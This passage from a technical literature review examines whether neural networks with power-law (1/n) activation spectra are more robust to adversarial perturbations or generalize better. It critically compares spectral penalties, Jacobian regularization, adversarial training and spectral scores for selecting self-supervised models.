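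The comparison with Jacobian regularization is the most damaging for the 1/n idea. This method penalizes sensitivity directly. In the version that Nassar and colleagues used, the penalty on a batch of B images is

$$\frac{\beta_J}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left\lVert \nabla_{s_i} L \right\rVert^2 ,$$

the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is the same gradient that an attacker follows. Networks with this penalty were more robust to attack than networks with the spectral penalty, and their spectra did not follow 1/n. The spectral penalty did better only on images with added white noise, where it narrowed the gap and, in the convolutional network, came out ahead.

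Nassar and colleagues conclude that networks with a 1/n spectrum are robust but that robust networks need not have one. The second claim is well supported, but the first is too strong, since the perceptron with the penalty on only its last layer was no more robust. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper called the 1/n spectrum "neither necessary nor sufficient" for adversarial robustness, which fits the results better.

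Reviewers also asked for a test on natural images such as CIFAR-10. Nassar and colleagues agreed that it would strengthen the paper but left it for later. They replied that they had chosen MNIST because simple networks learn it at a small learning rate and without other forms of regularization that could confound the result. They added that both kinds of image probably have a high enough dimension to justify a 1/n target. This supports the choice of target but doesn't show that reaching it would help on photographs. If photographs have a higher dimension than MNIST digits, the torus calculation predicts a smaller benefit for them.

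Another reviewer noticed that the spectra of the Jacobian-regularized networks seemed to decay much faster than 1/n, and asked what would happen with a target exponent above 1.

### Trying other exponents

Gerum and colleagues ran that experiment in 2022. Their penalty is simpler:

$$\beta\,\lvert \alpha - \alpha_{\text{target}} \rvert ,$$

where α is the exponent fitted over the straight-looking part of the spectrum. It constrains one number where the earlier penalty constrains almost every eigenvalue, so a bent spectrum with the right average slope incurs no cost. They tried a weak penalty (β = 0.1) and a strong one (β = 1) and copied the architectures of Nassar and colleagues fairly closely, with tanh units.

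In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, trained on MNIST with target exponents from 0.6 to 5, robustness rose with the exponent. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, staying between 93% and 95%. The best exponent was around 3 with the weak penalty, but no target beat the unregularized network with the strong penalty. A perceptron with three hidden layers behaved similarly and was most robust at an exponent of about 2.

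Results for convolutional networks were less consistent. On MNIST, accuracy tended to be higher at lower exponents, no exponent was clearly best for robustness, and the strong penalty helped only against PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest with the weak penalty and an exponent below 1, whereas robustness had a broad peak at an exponent near 3. Gerum and colleagues did not test dense networks on CIFAR-10 because the networks' accuracy was too low.

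These results are hard to reconcile with a special role for α = 1. Gerum and colleagues suggest that networks that learn a task well may end up with an exponent near 1 for other reasons, so forcing it to 1 brings no benefit. They also speculate that cortex needs a high-dimensional code because it serves many tasks, while a network that only has to sort images into ten classes can rely on a few features. This is plausible, but they did not vary the number of tasks, which would be the obvious test.

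In one control experiment, the weak penalty's target matched the exponent the network would have reached anyway, and robustness was the same as without the penalty. The weak penalty therefore seems to have few side effects. The strong penalty generally gave more robustness than the weak one, even at similar exponents, so part of its benefit must come from something other than the exponent.

### The 1/n penalty on photographs

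Holzhausen and colleagues ran the test on natural images that the reviewers had wanted, though with very small networks. They trained perceptrons with one hidden layer of ReLU-type units on CIFAR-10, using the 1/n penalty of Nassar and colleagues, Jacobian regularization, an L2 penalty on the weights, or no penalty. They attacked each network with FGSM and ten-step PGD, and also perturbed the images in random directions.

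The network with the 1/n penalty did as badly as the plain one under both attacks, and worse under random perturbations. Of the three penalties, L2 gave the most robustness, followed by Jacobian regularization, which reduced accuracy less than L2 did. These two penalties produced steeper spectra than plain training.

The 1/n penalty reduced the gradient of the hidden layer, yet it brought no benefit. Holzhausen and colleagues mapped the gradient over a random plane through one example image and found that it changed abruptly from place to place. They suggest that the penalty made the response more tightly folded, with a slope that is moderate at each point but keeps changing direction. This explanation is reasonable, but one plane through one image is weak evidence for it.

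The most robust network in the study learned its hidden layer without backpropagation, using a local rule from Krotov and Hopfield. For each image, the hidden unit that responds most strongly shifts its weights toward the image, another high-ranking unit shifts its weights away, and the rest don't change. Only the readout on top learns from labels. The hidden layer's spectrum was close to a straight line up to about rank 800, and unlike the penalized network's, it stayed that way when the inputs were white noise.

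The most robust network had a power-law spectrum without being forced toward one, but this supports the spectral theory only tentatively, for three reasons. First, the network was also the least accurate, and Holzhausen and colleagues measured robustness only on images that each network had classified correctly, so it may have been tested on an easier set. Second, they removed some noisy weights before measuring the spectrum, which made it straighter. Third, the layer already appeared to have a power-law spectrum on CIFAR-10 before training.

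*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* reports a similar combination of robustness and power-law decay using a different local method, which trains a three-layer perceptron one layer at a time. Each layer's loss controls the ratio between the distance separating images of different classes and the distance separating images of the same class. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, the resulting networks withstood FGSM attacks and random noise better than a network trained by backpropagation, and their spectra followed a broken power law with a faster-decaying tail. But the training keeps the classes apart by design, which could explain the robustness on its own, with the spectrum as a by-product.

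### Why the results differ

| Study | Network and images | Exponent forced | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nassar and colleagues | One hidden layer, sigmoid, MNIST | 1 | Better |
| | Three hidden layers, MNIST | 1, last layer only | None |
| | Three hidden layers, MNIST | 1, all layers | Better |
| Gerum and colleagues | One hidden layer, tanh, MNIST | 0.6 to 5 | Improves as α rises |
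| | Three hidden layers, tanh, MNIST | Range | Best near 2 |
| | Convolutional, MNIST | Range | Better under PGD only, no clear best α |
| | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Range | Best near 3 |
| Holzhausen and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU-type, CIFAR-10 | 1 | None under attack, worse under random noise |

The images are one likely source of disagreement, because how a layer must change its inputs to reach a target exponent depends on the spectrum of those inputs. Paquette and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1.35 for the pixels of CIFAR-10 over ranks 11 to 200. Suppose a linear layer receives 1,000 input directions with exactly that exponent, keeps them in order and only rescales them. It has to amplify the weak directions relative to the strong ones to reach an exponent of 1, but suppress the weak ones to reach 2.

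The table below shows the squared distance that a perturbation of length 1 moves the activations, divided by the layer's total variance. The first input direction has variance 1.

| Exponent of the layer | Random perturbation | Worst-case perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.35 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 0.83 |

Random noise does less harm as the exponent rises. A worst-case perturbation does the least harm at 1.35, where the layer treats every direction alike, and more harm on either side. So in this simple setting, the best exponent for resisting an attack is the exponent of the data. A 1/n target on CIFAR-10 is below the data's exponent, which may partly explain why the penalty hurt under random noise. The model doesn't explain why Gerum and colleagues found the best robustness near 3. It has no classifier, and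 a large change in the activations does harm only if it crosses a boundary between classes.

The attacks are a second problem. Nassar et al. and Gerum et al. both print a formula for PGD that adds 0.01 times the gradient to the image in each of 40 steps. The usual version uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by a fixed amount. If their code follows the printed formula, no pixel can move by more than 0.4 times its largest gradient over the 40 steps. With gradients below 0.125, the attack never reaches its limit of ε = 0.05. A network could then look robust merely because its loss gradient is tiny, which happens whenever the network is very confident.

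FGSM does not have this weakness, since it uses only the sign of the gradient. It is therefore suspicious that the strong penalty protected the convolutional network on MNIST against PGD but not against FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack. The same flaw would make Jacobian regularization look more robust than it is, because that method is designed to shrink the gradient. One reviewer of Nassar and colleagues asked why the accuracy of the Jacobian-regularized network never fell to zero, but thought misleading gradients were unlikely because the other curves did reach zero. The objection does not apply to the gains of the one-layer networks under FGSM, but a single-step attack is a weak test. An attack that needs no gradients would resolve the question with little effort.

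The strength of the penalty matters too. Nassar and colleagues tried three values of β, with three random seeds for each network, and showed the best value in their main results. A reviewer observed that these values barely changed the spectrum and suggested a wider range. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Holzhausen and colleagues, the fitted exponent missed the target of 1 by more than they had expected. Some of the disagreement may come from penalties that did not fully produce the intended spectrum.

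These experiments are hard to interpret because nobody can change a layer's spectrum during training and hold everything else fixed. The weights have to change, and with them the gradient, the distances between classes and the network's confidence. If different ways of reaching the same exponent gave the same robustness, the exponent would look like a cause. So far they have not. In Gerum and colleagues' experiments, strong and weak penalties gave different robustness at similar exponents, and in Nassar and colleagues' three-layer perceptrons, robustness depended on which layers the penalty covered.

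### Penalizing sensitivity instead of shape

If robustness depends on how strongly the features respond to small changes, it makes sense to penalize that response and leave the spectrum unconstrained. Yang and colleagues do this, starting from their lower bound on the adversarial distance. The bound grows as the largest feature gradient near the image shrinks.

Computing that maximum would be too slow, so they simplify it in steps. They first consider only the gradient at the image itself. They then replace the gradient with its upper limit, the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values, and finally penalize a sum of squares instead of the product:

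$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}^2\left(W^{l}\right),$$

where γ is the strength and L the number of layers. The sum leaves out the last layer, because anyone who reuses the features for a new task will replace it. An earlier method included the last layer, and in small networks training then mostly shrank the readout while the features stayed sensitive.

This penalty applies to the weights and has no target exponent. In a linear layer with white inputs, reducing the largest singular value while keeping the total variance fixed would flatten the activation spectrum, the opposite of what worked for Gerum and colleagues.

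It improved robustness in every setting that Yang and colleagues tried, though by very different amounts. They measured adversarial distance with an attack that uses only the network's decisions, so small gradients could not distort the measurement. On MNIST, a network with 2,000 hidden units became more robust but slightly less accurate. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet improved in both respects, mainly because the images easiest to attack moved further from the decision boundary. With self-supervised training, the gain was small.

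The largest effect came from transfer learning. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. Every version reached about 96% accuracy, but their robustness differed greatly. The most robust version was trained with the penalty on ImageNet and without it on CIFAR-10, where adding it usually reduced robustness. These networks are far larger than any in the experiments that tested the effect of the exponent on robustness. The attack used to measure robustness finds a nearby error, but not necessarily the nearest one, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

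### Forcing the spectrum for generalization

The generalization claim has had fewer direct tests. Gerum and colleagues found that the exponent had only small effects on the accuracy of dense networks. He and Ozay (2022), in *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, instead changed the spectrum after training. They describe self-supervised encoders as lying between collapse, where every image gets the same features, and white features. They report that the strength of regularization and the extra layers used only during training both influence the exponent, which measures where an encoder lies between these extremes.

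The PostMan-Pat method enforces a chosen exponent on the features of a trained encoder. It improved label efficiency (accuracy with few labelled examples) and transfer to new tasks across several training methods and architectures. The exponent's effect was most noticeable when labels were scarce.

The simplest way to change a spectrum after training is to rescale the principal directions. Multiplying the nth direction by √n, for instance, turns an exponent of 2 into 1. Any linear classifier on the old features has an exact equivalent on the new ones, so rescaling changes only which classifier training tends to produce, because a penalty on large weights or a limit on training time now favours different directions. Regression theory suggests that this matters a great deal when labels are few, but little when there are enough of them to determine the classifier. Because rescaling a finished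 encoder leaves the information in its features unchanged, it isolates the effect of the spectrum much better than penalising the spectrum during training does.

Even a completely flat spectrum can help. *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) adds a whitening layer at the end of the encoder during both training and evaluation, and reports better features with several training methods, as measured by linear probes and a nearest-neighbour classifier. If generalization were always best at α = 1, forcing α to 0 should often have done harm. This result conflicts less than it seems to with the whitened perceptron result of Nassar and colleagues, who whitened a middle layer and measured robustness. Whitening during training may also change what the encoder learns, so the benefit may not come from the flat spectrum itself.

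The largest network with a forced exponent is the ResNet-50 in Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski's *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They trained it without labels on 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and applied a slope penalty like that of Gerum and colleagues to one late layer. They measured how well the network matched 168 recording sites in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, rather than its robustness or accuracy. As the measured exponent rose, the neurons predicted the network's units much better, explaining up to 29% of their variance compared with 12% without the penalty. The units predicted the neurons somewhat less well.

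Kostousov and colleagues estimated the slope from only the 5th to 15th eigenvalues, so they did not need batches larger than the layer. That requirement had helped confine Nassar and colleagues to small networks. But eleven eigenvalues near the top of the spectrum provide little information about the tail, where the smoothness theorem applies. Kostousov and colleagues also found that penalized networks whose exponent stayed close to the unpenalized network's were harder to predict from the neurons than the unpenalized network was. The penalty had changed the representation while barely moving the exponent, so it is risky to attribute the other results to the exponent alone.

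## Spectra of robust and fragile networks compared

A penalty that forces the spectrum to decay with a chosen exponent also changes other properties of a network, so several groups have instead measured the spectra of networks that are robust for another reason, usually adversarial training. Within one architecture, robust networks usually have slightly steeper spectra than fragile ones. Across architectures the relationship is weak, and counts of effective dimensions give conflicting results. These comparisons cannot show that the exponent causes robustness.

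### One architecture, trained two ways

Adversarial training perturbs images to fool the network throughout training and teaches it to classify them correctly. Kong and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They showed each network 2,816 ImageNet photographs, computed the eigenspectra of several layers, and fitted exponents over ranks 10 to 999. They repeated this with three random samples of photographs.

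In both architectures, the robust version had higher exponents across layers. This held for fits to ranks 1 to 1,000 and for lower-resolution images. However, the robust networks' exponents were all well below 1. Kong and colleagues consider this consistent with the smoothness theorem, since larger perturbations can still fool these networks. But no known network is perfectly robust, so by that reasoning an exponent below 1 could never count against the theory.

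A small difference in exponent can reflect a sizeable change in the tail. Raising the exponent by 0.1 lowers the variance at rank 999 by 37% relative to the variance at rank 10. Sampling bias should also be similar in two versions of the same layer, so the difference between their exponents is more trustworthy than either exponent alone.

The best-controlled comparison uses a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained seven copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens (word fragments) in the same order. One copy trained normally. For the other six, part of the loss came from a ten-step attack on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. Elimadi fitted a decay exponent to each layer's eigenspectrum over ranks 6 to 691 and averaged the exponents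 across layers.

| Increase in loss under attack | Mean α | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.642 (standard training) | 0.923 | 3.82 |
| 0.655 | 0.947 | 3.69 |
| 0.556 | 0.955 | 3.70 |
| 0.495 | 0.961 | 3.68 |
| 0.494 | 0.964 | 3.78 |
| 0.413 | 0.976 | 3.73 |
| 0.362 | 0.987 | 3.72 |

The seven copies rank in the same order by exponent as by robustness. The most robust copy lost 78% less under attack than the standard one, but its exponent was only 7% higher. With a second text collection, the exponent rose from 0.929 to 0.994. The spectra of the weight matrices hardly changed, so a study of weights alone would have missed the effect.

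The lower participation ratios are weak evidence for the same trend, though Elimadi treats them as further support. All six adversarially trained copies have lower ratios than the standard one, but the three least robust of the six have the lowest. A participation ratio below 4 depends almost entirely on a few leading directions, and the exponent fit leaves out most of these.

The table also doesn't establish that the spectrum approaches 1/n. In the one layer that Elimadi studied most closely, the exponent rose only from 0.807 to 0.838. Elimadi ran each setting once and measured robustness with the same attack used in training, which can move embeddings to points that don't correspond to any real text.

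### Forty networks

Kong and colleagues then looked for the same relationship across 40 ImageNet networks, 26 with standard training and 14 trained with one of four methods for improving robustness. They averaged adversarial accuracy over several versions of projected gradient descent, each with 20 steps. The perturbations were small, at most 1/1020 per pixel in one version, because larger ones would have reduced most networks' accuracy to chance. Many studies of smaller images allow changes of 8/255, 32 times as large.

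They took each network's exponent from the layer that best predicted the responses of neurons in macaque V1. This exponent correlated with adversarial accuracy at R = 0.362 (p = 0.022), so it accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. When they chose the layer with a different regression method, the correlation fell to 0.159 (p = 0.327). If the 40 networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.362 would run from about 0.06 to 0.60, so the true correlation could be moderate or almost zero. But several networks share an architecture, so they are not fully independent.

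The accuracy of the V1 predictions correlated much more strongly with robustness (R = 0.772, or 0.696 under the other regression method). But in networks trained against attacks of increasing size, this accuracy stopped improving well before the largest attacks, so it does not track robustness to larger perturbations.

A weak correlation across networks is consistent with the results for matched pairs. Suppose four architectures have different exponents under standard training, and adversarial training raises each exponent by 0.1 and each adversarial accuracy by 40 percentage points. The table gives two versions of this example, which differ only in how robust the architectures are under standard training.

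| Architecture | α, standard → robust | Accuracy, version 1 | Accuracy, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 → 0.4 | 20% → 60% | 35% → 75% |
| B | 0.5 → 0.6 | 20% → 60% | 25% → 65% |
| C | 0.7 → 0.8 | 20% → 60% | 15% → 55% |
| D | 0.9 → 1.0 | 20% → 60% | 5% → 45% |
| **Correlation across all eight networks** | | **0.22** | **−0.29** |

In version 1, the correlation is low because the exponents vary much more between architectures than between the two kinds of training. If s is the standard deviation of the exponents under standard training and d is the rise from adversarial training, then

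$$R = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4s^2}} .$$

A correlation of 0.362 would arise if d were about three-quarters of s. In version 2, architectures with higher exponents happen to be less robust, so the overall correlation is negative even though every pair shows the expected rise.

Exponents vary between architectures for many reasons unrelated to robustness, such as layer normalization. The chosen layers also differ in depth and width, so sampling bias affects them differently. A matched comparison removes most of these differences. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) likewise analyses the link between rank and robustness to unfamiliar data only within groups of models that share an architecture and a training strategy.

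Robustness also depends on the classifier on top of the features. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) considers a linear classifier whose inputs have a power-law spectrum and whose target lies along the leading direction. For classifiers that match the target equally well, a steeper spectrum makes successful attacks less likely. But at the same exponent, a classifier that misplaces weight on tail directions is more vulnerable than one that misplaces it on leading directions. Two networks with the same exponent can therefore differ in robustness.

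### Fine image detail

Kong and colleagues suggest that robust networks have steeper spectra because they respond less to fine detail. Finer detail has a higher spatial frequency, meaning more light-dark cycles across the image. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, but many perturbations do not, so a perturbation that is small overall can be large relative to the image at high frequencies. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) reports that the ratio of signal to perturbation falls roughly as a power law with frequency, and that models trained on low-frequency signals are more robust than those trained on high-frequency ones.

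Adversarial training should therefore make a network rely less on fine detail. Later principal components tend to carry that detail, so suppressing it removes variance from the tail of the spectrum and raises the decay exponent.

To test this, Kong and colleagues showed the networks 1,000 Gabor patches, striped patterns that fade at the edges, and recorded the frequency at which each unit responded most. Many units in every network preferred the highest frequency tested, but fewer did in the robust versions. A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely these preferences matched those of macaque V1 neurons. It rose from 0.763 in the standard ResNet-50 to 0.817 in the robust version, and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 increase was only about half the standard deviation between simulated experiments.

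Across the 40 networks, this score correlated with adversarial accuracy at R = 0.544, and at 0.624 under the other method of choosing a layer. The preferred frequencies seem to track robustness more closely than the exponent does, which makes sense if the exponent reflects fine detail only indirectly. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) supports this explanation with a different test. When the researchers rebuilt a photograph from only its ten largest singular values, which removes most of the detail, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 made better predictions than a standard one.

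But ignoring fine detail is probably not enough to make a network robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to classify images and match activity in different regions of human visual cortex. They used the frequencies in successful attacks to estimate which frequencies each network relied on. Networks that relied less on the highest band were more robust (rank correlation −0.81), but robustness was even more strongly correlated with greater reliance on a middle band that people use to recognize objects (0.98).

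Shao and colleagues then trained new networks on altered images that biased them toward particular frequency bands. Biasing networks toward the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it, despite the correlation of 0.98. Biasing them toward low frequencies improved robustness modestly, although it changed their reliance on frequency much more than matching brain activity had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more human-like features. If so, a steeper spectrum that results from the shift may also be a by-product.

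### Robustness without adversarial training

Two other kinds of network became robust without training on attacks, and their spectra give mixed support to the theory. One is the perceptron that *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* trains layer by layer with geometry-aware learning (GAL). Its spectra and those of a conventionally trained network with the same architecture both follow broken power laws. They differ mainly in the second segment, where the conventional network's spectrum decays more slowly, and the researchers attribute that network's weak robustness to the slower decay.

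Their other results fit that explanation. GAL's deeper layers were more robust than its earlier ones, and the entropy of its normalized eigenvalues fell from layer to layer, so variance became concentrated in fewer directions. Still, the two training methods differ in far more than the spectra they produce.

The location of the bend may also depend partly on the architecture. Each hidden layer has 1,000 units but each image has only 784 pixels, so without the nonlinearity the last 216 eigenvalues would be zero. Some change of slope would therefore be unsurprising with any training method, so the similarity to the broken power law in later analyses of mouse cortex is only suggestive.

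The second case is a simulation of mouse V1. Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, took an existing model of 51,978 neurons whose connections and cell types follow biological measurements, and trained its connection strengths on five visual tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits. For 2,800 natural images, the model's exponent was somewhat higher than the one reported for mouse V1, while the convolutional networks they tested had lower exponents. The model's spectrum was already close to the mouse spectrum before training, so this similarity must come largely from the wiring and cell types.

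When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the digits, the V1 model kept much more of its accuracy than the convolutional networks did, although it was slightly less accurate on clean digits. Convolutional networks trained on one strength of noise also did poorly at other strengths. The V1 model's greater robustness seems to agree with the theory, but the results from the control models do not. These were simplified versions of the V1 model, made for instance by replacing its layered wiring with random connections or its 111 neuron types with two. They had even higher exponents than the full model but were less robust to noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory predicts the opposite.

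They also suggest that the model is robust because each neuron receives 278 inputs on average and can average out noise in individual pixels. Averaging 278 independent noise values equally reduces their standard deviation about 17-fold, whereas averaging nine, as in a three-by-three filter, reduces it only threefold. This would work against random noise, but an attacker can choose changes that all push in the same direction and so do not average out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about adversarial robustness.

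### Low-rank representations

Before the mouse results, some researchers had proposed that robust networks should use few directions. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) added a penalty that keeps a layer's activations close to a low-dimensional subspace. During training only, the activations also pass through a matrix of limited rank, and the penalty is the squared difference between the result and the original activations. Because the same matrix applies to every batch, the activations for the whole dataset have to lie near the same subspace.

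They trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and then attacked the networks with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The attacker has full access to the network in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50.

| Largest change per pixel | No penalty, white-box | Low-rank penalty, white-box | Low-rank penalty, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
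| 16/255 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed at 95.4%. The black-box attack did far more damage than the white-box attack, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as much damage as one without it. The white-box attack probably failed because the gradients had become uninformative, so its results greatly overstate the network's robustness. The ResNet-18 results do not have this problem, and they show a much smaller gain. White-box accuracy at 8/255 rose from 26.7% to 31.3% with the penalty on one layer and to 37.6% with it on two.

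Sanyal and colleagues also found that the last layer of the *unpenalized* ResNet-50 had an effective rank of only about 10, as one would expect for a classifier with ten classes. So a low-rank final representation does not by itself make a network robust.

Other early results are mixed. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2020) describes a robust training method whose features needed fewer principal components to reach 99% of the variance than those of standard or adversarially trained networks. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) found that dimensionality in early layers predicted vulnerability to attack. In *Parseval Networks* (2017), by contrast, limiting how much each layer can amplify its input improved robustness and gave representations that used about 81% and 56% of the available dimensions in two upper layers.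 Another training method also improved robustness, but its representations used only 0.4% of the dimensions in the same layers. Networks can evidently become more robust while using either a large or a very small share of the available dimensions.

Results for weight matrices also conflict. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites earlier evidence that adversarial training lowers the effective rank of weights, but in its own experiments, networks with higher effective rank were more robust to injected noise. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that replacing a language model's weight matrices with low-rank versions reduced the accuracy lost under attack. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), adversarial training worked better with a method that raised the rank of the weights than with one that lowered it.

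### What adversarial training does to effective rank

The effect of adversarial training on activations depends partly on the inputs. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) measured how a ResNet-50's activations vary around individual photographs, using the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. As adversarial training grew stronger, the stable rank fell slightly for ordinary alterations of the photographs but rose for random noise.

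The effect of adversarial training may also depend on how hard the task is for the network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the number of features a layer represents from the entropy of its sparse features, which a separate network extracts from the activations. Adversarial training raised this number when the task was easy relative to the network's capacity and lowered it when the task was hard. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, though the measure is not an effective rank of the covariance matrix.

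There is little direct evidence for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that further training on corrupted images did not fundamentally change a transformer's sparse features. Despite the title, the corruptions were general high- and low-frequency distortions, not perturbations chosen to cause errors. The robustness gains did not extend to other kinds of corruption.

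Two larger comparisons link robustness with low dimensionality, but neither measures activations. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated an effective dimensionality from the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. The adversarial training methods they highlight reduced it by 19% to 31% on average. Networks with lower values were generally more robust, although some ResNet and VGG models did not fit the trend.

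Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was at least 90% confident. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio of the samples fell from about 3,060 (out of a possible 3,072) in a standard network to about 250 in the most robust ones. For real photographs of one class, it is about 10. The trend also held for ImageNet networks, including vision transformers.

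Part of this correlation comes from the sampling method. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so its samples stay close to their starting points, which vary in almost every direction. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance from the starting point to the sample approached zero as the participation ratio rose. A high ratio may therefore be largely a result of fragility, and if so, it cannot explain why a network is fragile.

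## Spectral scores for choosing among self-supervised models

Generalization research has given spectra a practical use in choosing among networks trained without labels. Self-supervised training usually produces many networks that differ in hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Researchers typically compare them by training a linear probe on each, but this requires labels, and success on one task does not guarantee success on another. The training loss is often a poor guide to how useful the features are. Garrido and colleagues point out that researchers have therefore tuned self-supervised methods with labels all along, which is a problem in fields where labels are scarce. A score computed from the activations alone would not require labels. The two main spectral scores are the exponent α, which should be near 1 according to the generalization claim, and the entropy rank, which should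 be high.

### Dimensional collapse

Many self-supervised methods train on several views of the same image, such as two random crops. An encoder turns each view into features, and a small network called the projector turns the features into embeddings. Training makes the embeddings of different views of the same image more similar. Afterwards, users normally discard the projector and keep the encoder.

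A network could satisfy this objective without learning anything. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly identical embeddings, from dimensional collapse, where the embeddings vary only within a low-dimensional subspace. Dimensional collapse appears in the eigenspectrum as a long run of eigenvalues close to zero.

Training objectives counter collapse in different ways. SimCLR, a contrastive method, pushes the embeddings of different images apart. Barlow Twins instead uses the correlation $C_{ij}$ between unit i's response to one view and unit j's response to the other:

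$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2 .$$

The first sum rewards units that respond the same way to both views. The second penalizes units that duplicate one another, so two identical units add 2λ to the loss. VICReg has separate terms for the two kinds of collapse. Its variance term penalizes any unit whose standard deviation falls below 1, and its covariance term penalizes the squared covariances between different units.

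If such penalties fully succeeded, the embeddings would be white. Agrawal and colleagues note that a large enough λ in Barlow Twins would force α to 0, but they argue that the best features have α near 1. These claims don't quite conflict, because the penalty applies to the projector's output and they measure α in the encoder.

### Testing α as a score

Ghosh and three colleagues described the first experiments in a preprint and developed them into the α-ReQ paper. They took nine networks pretrained on ImageNet: three VGGs (plain convolutional networks), three ResNets and three vision transformers. They measured α at several layers of each network and trained linear probes on the same layers, using images of objects from STL-10 and indoor scenes from MIT67. They also compared ResNet-50 networks trained with labels, with SimCLR, with Barlow Twins and with BYOL, another self-supervised method.

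If accuracy peaks at α = 1, its correlation with α should be positive below 1 and negative above it. The preprint's figure captions give this pattern:

| Dataset | Correlation where α < 1 | Correlation where α > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.493 | −0.922 |
| MIT67 | 0.708 | −0.667 |

The main text of both versions gives −0.922 for STL-10, both when α is below 1 and when it is above 1. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the value below 1 would mean that accuracy falls as α rises toward 1, which contradicts the paper's conclusion.

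A more serious problem is that many of the data points are layers of the same networks. Most intermediate layers had α below 1 in the convolutional networks and above 1 in the transformers, while the deepest layers of all the networks had α close to 1. Accuracy rose with depth, so the correlations would have these signs even if the spectrum had no effect on accuracy. Layers of the same network are also not independent observations, so the reported significance levels are hard to interpret.

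ResNets trained with labels did not follow the pattern on MIT67. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these networks represent local detail and lack the information needed to recognize whole scenes. They therefore limit their claim to features that contain information relevant to the task. This is reasonable, but checking that condition requires labels, which weakens the case for α as a label-free score.

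In another experiment, they retrained the upper layers of ResNet-50 networks on STL-10 with 15% label noise. As accuracy improved over 30 epochs, α approached 1. Training time could have caused both changes, just as depth could have in the comparison of layers.

The Barlow Twins experiments are a better test because they compare separately trained networks. Agrawal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 while varying λ, the projector's size and the learning rate. After the same number of training steps, the loss could no longer be used to identify the better networks, but α corresponded closely to test accuracy. They report the same relation for SimCLR. However, λ directly controls how strongly training flattens the embeddings, so α may partly be an indirect measure of λ.

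Their selection procedure also uses some labels. It starts with an α range of 0 to 1, trains linear probes on the networks within that range, and adjusts the range according to the probes' accuracy. It saves time by skipping probes for the other networks. On one graphics processor, computing α for ImageNet took about 4 minutes, compared with 58 for a probe. Both times are short compared with pretraining a network.

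### Testing entropy rank

Garrido and colleagues ran a larger study of 110 models, trained with five methods and tested on 11 datasets. The methods were SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO, in which one copy of the network learns to match another. Garrido and colleagues computed the entropy rank of each model's embeddings on 25,600 training images and used it to predict how well a linear probe would do on the encoder's features.

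They reason that a linear readout cannot have a substantially higher rank than its input, so features confined to a few directions cannot fit a target that needs many. The highest attainable training accuracy rises with rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes. This result concerns only ordinary rank and training accuracy, so they needed experiments to extend it to test accuracy on other datasets. They found that training and test accuracy were closely related, that networks with better embeddings had better features, and that rank on ImageNet correlated with rank on other datasets at above 0.99.

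To select a hyperparameter value, they took the network with the highest entropy rank. The table compares the resulting ImageNet accuracy of the encoder's features with the accuracy from selecting by α and from selecting with ImageNet validation labels.

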